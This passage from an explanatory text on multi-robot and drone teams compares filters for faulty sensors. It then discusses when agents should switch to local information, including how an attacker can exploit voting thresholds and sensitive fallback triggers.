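In the last two rows, "accurate" means within the error that each method had without faults, so the standard differs between methods. The first row is a fairer comparison, and DGF-Asym clearly performs better there. But when 40 or 60 per cent of the robots were faulty, the AOL methods were more accurate, especially in teams of ten. DGF-Asym also took several minutes to reach a stable answer.

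Of the three learned filters, only this one can teach a robot to rely less on its own sensor. It works slowly, because the self-weight can change by at most 0.1 every 25 seconds. After a sensor breaks, the self-weight takes at least 125 seconds to fall from 0.5 to its minimum of 0.005. A reading that is 20 metres off moves the robot's estimate by 10 metres at a weight of 0.5, but by only 10 centimetres at the minimum. In a preliminary test with ten robots, the method protected those with working sensors better than it helped those with faulty ones. Robots with working sensors gathered near the goal, while those with faulty sensors or no view of it stayed further away. One likely reason is that a robot with a bad sensor judges its teammates against an estimate that the sensor has already corrupted.

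A simple trimmed average is better in this respect because it treats an agent's own report like any other. An agent with a faulty sensor therefore ends up with the same good estimate as everyone else. But the agent has to give up its own reading completely, which would be a mistake for the only drone that has seen the hiker.

### When to fall back on local information

If filtering fails, agents can stop using shared information and act only on their own local information. Designers have to decide what triggers the switch, such as a set time without messages, too many rejected messages, or too few teammates confirming a plan.

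*IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the last of these. Suppose a task needs at least three honest agents, and a team has five honest agents and one attacker. A natural rule is for each agent to go ahead if at least four agents, including itself, say they are ready, and to give up otherwise. If exactly three honest agents are ready, the attacker can tell some of them that it is ready and others that it isn't. Some then count four and go ahead, while others count three and give up. Raising the threshold to five creates the same problem when exactly four honest agents are ready.

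The solution is to repeat the count over several rounds and keep secret which round is the last. An agent needs four confirmations to stay in before the last round and three to act at the end. If the attacker splits the team early, too few agents remain in the next round and they all give up safely. The attack works only at exactly the right moment, so if the last round is equally likely to be any of ten, the chance of a split is at most 10 per cent. The agents need a shared source of random numbers that the attacker cannot predict. The rule also makes them give up more often than necessary. Three ready agents would be enough for the task, but the attacker can usually stop them by saying nothing.

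In the stretcher example, drone 2 normally follows drone 1's radio messages, and the pair succeed 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how much a fallback lowers their success rate if an attacker reverses one message in ten.

| What the drones do | Success |
|---|---|
| Keep using the radio | 63% |
| Both switch to the agreed rule "always go north" | 50% |
| Drone 2 switches to its own sensor | 49% |
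| Drone 2 goes north, but drone 1 still follows its sensor | 35% |

Switching makes things worse in every case, most of all when one drone switches to the agreed rule without the other. The agreed rule is better only when more than about 29 per cent of messages are false. Likewise, an agent that leaves the wind-speed team because of one liar more than doubles its typical error.

A sensitive trigger therefore helps an attacker. If the drones switch as soon as one message in ten looks false, the attacker can reduce their success from 70 to 50 per cent by corrupting a tenth of the messages. The false messages don't have to be believable, because the attacker wants the drones to notice them. With the trigger at 29 per cent, the attacker must corrupt nearly three times as many messages to do the same damage. An attacker that knows the threshold can stay just below it, but the team still succeeds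 about half the time. In practice the drones would have to estimate the share of false messages from a limited sample, so they should wait for enough evidence before switching.

Agents that change their self-weight gradually are harder to exploit. Husain and Kaiser limit how fast their robots can change it, so a short burst of interference cannot make a robot ignore its teammates, but the limit also delays the response to a real fault. Agents can also drop one suspicious sender and keep listening to the rest.

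The drones need to coordinate the switch, as the 35 per cent in the last row shows, but they cannot rely on a suspect radio channel to do so. An operator could order everyone to switch, but an attacker could forge that order, so it needs the same checks as any other instruction. Alternatively, the drones could be set before take-off to switch whenever a scheduled signal fails to arrive. They will switch together if all of them miss the signal, but a jammer could then force the whole team to switch by blocking that one signal.
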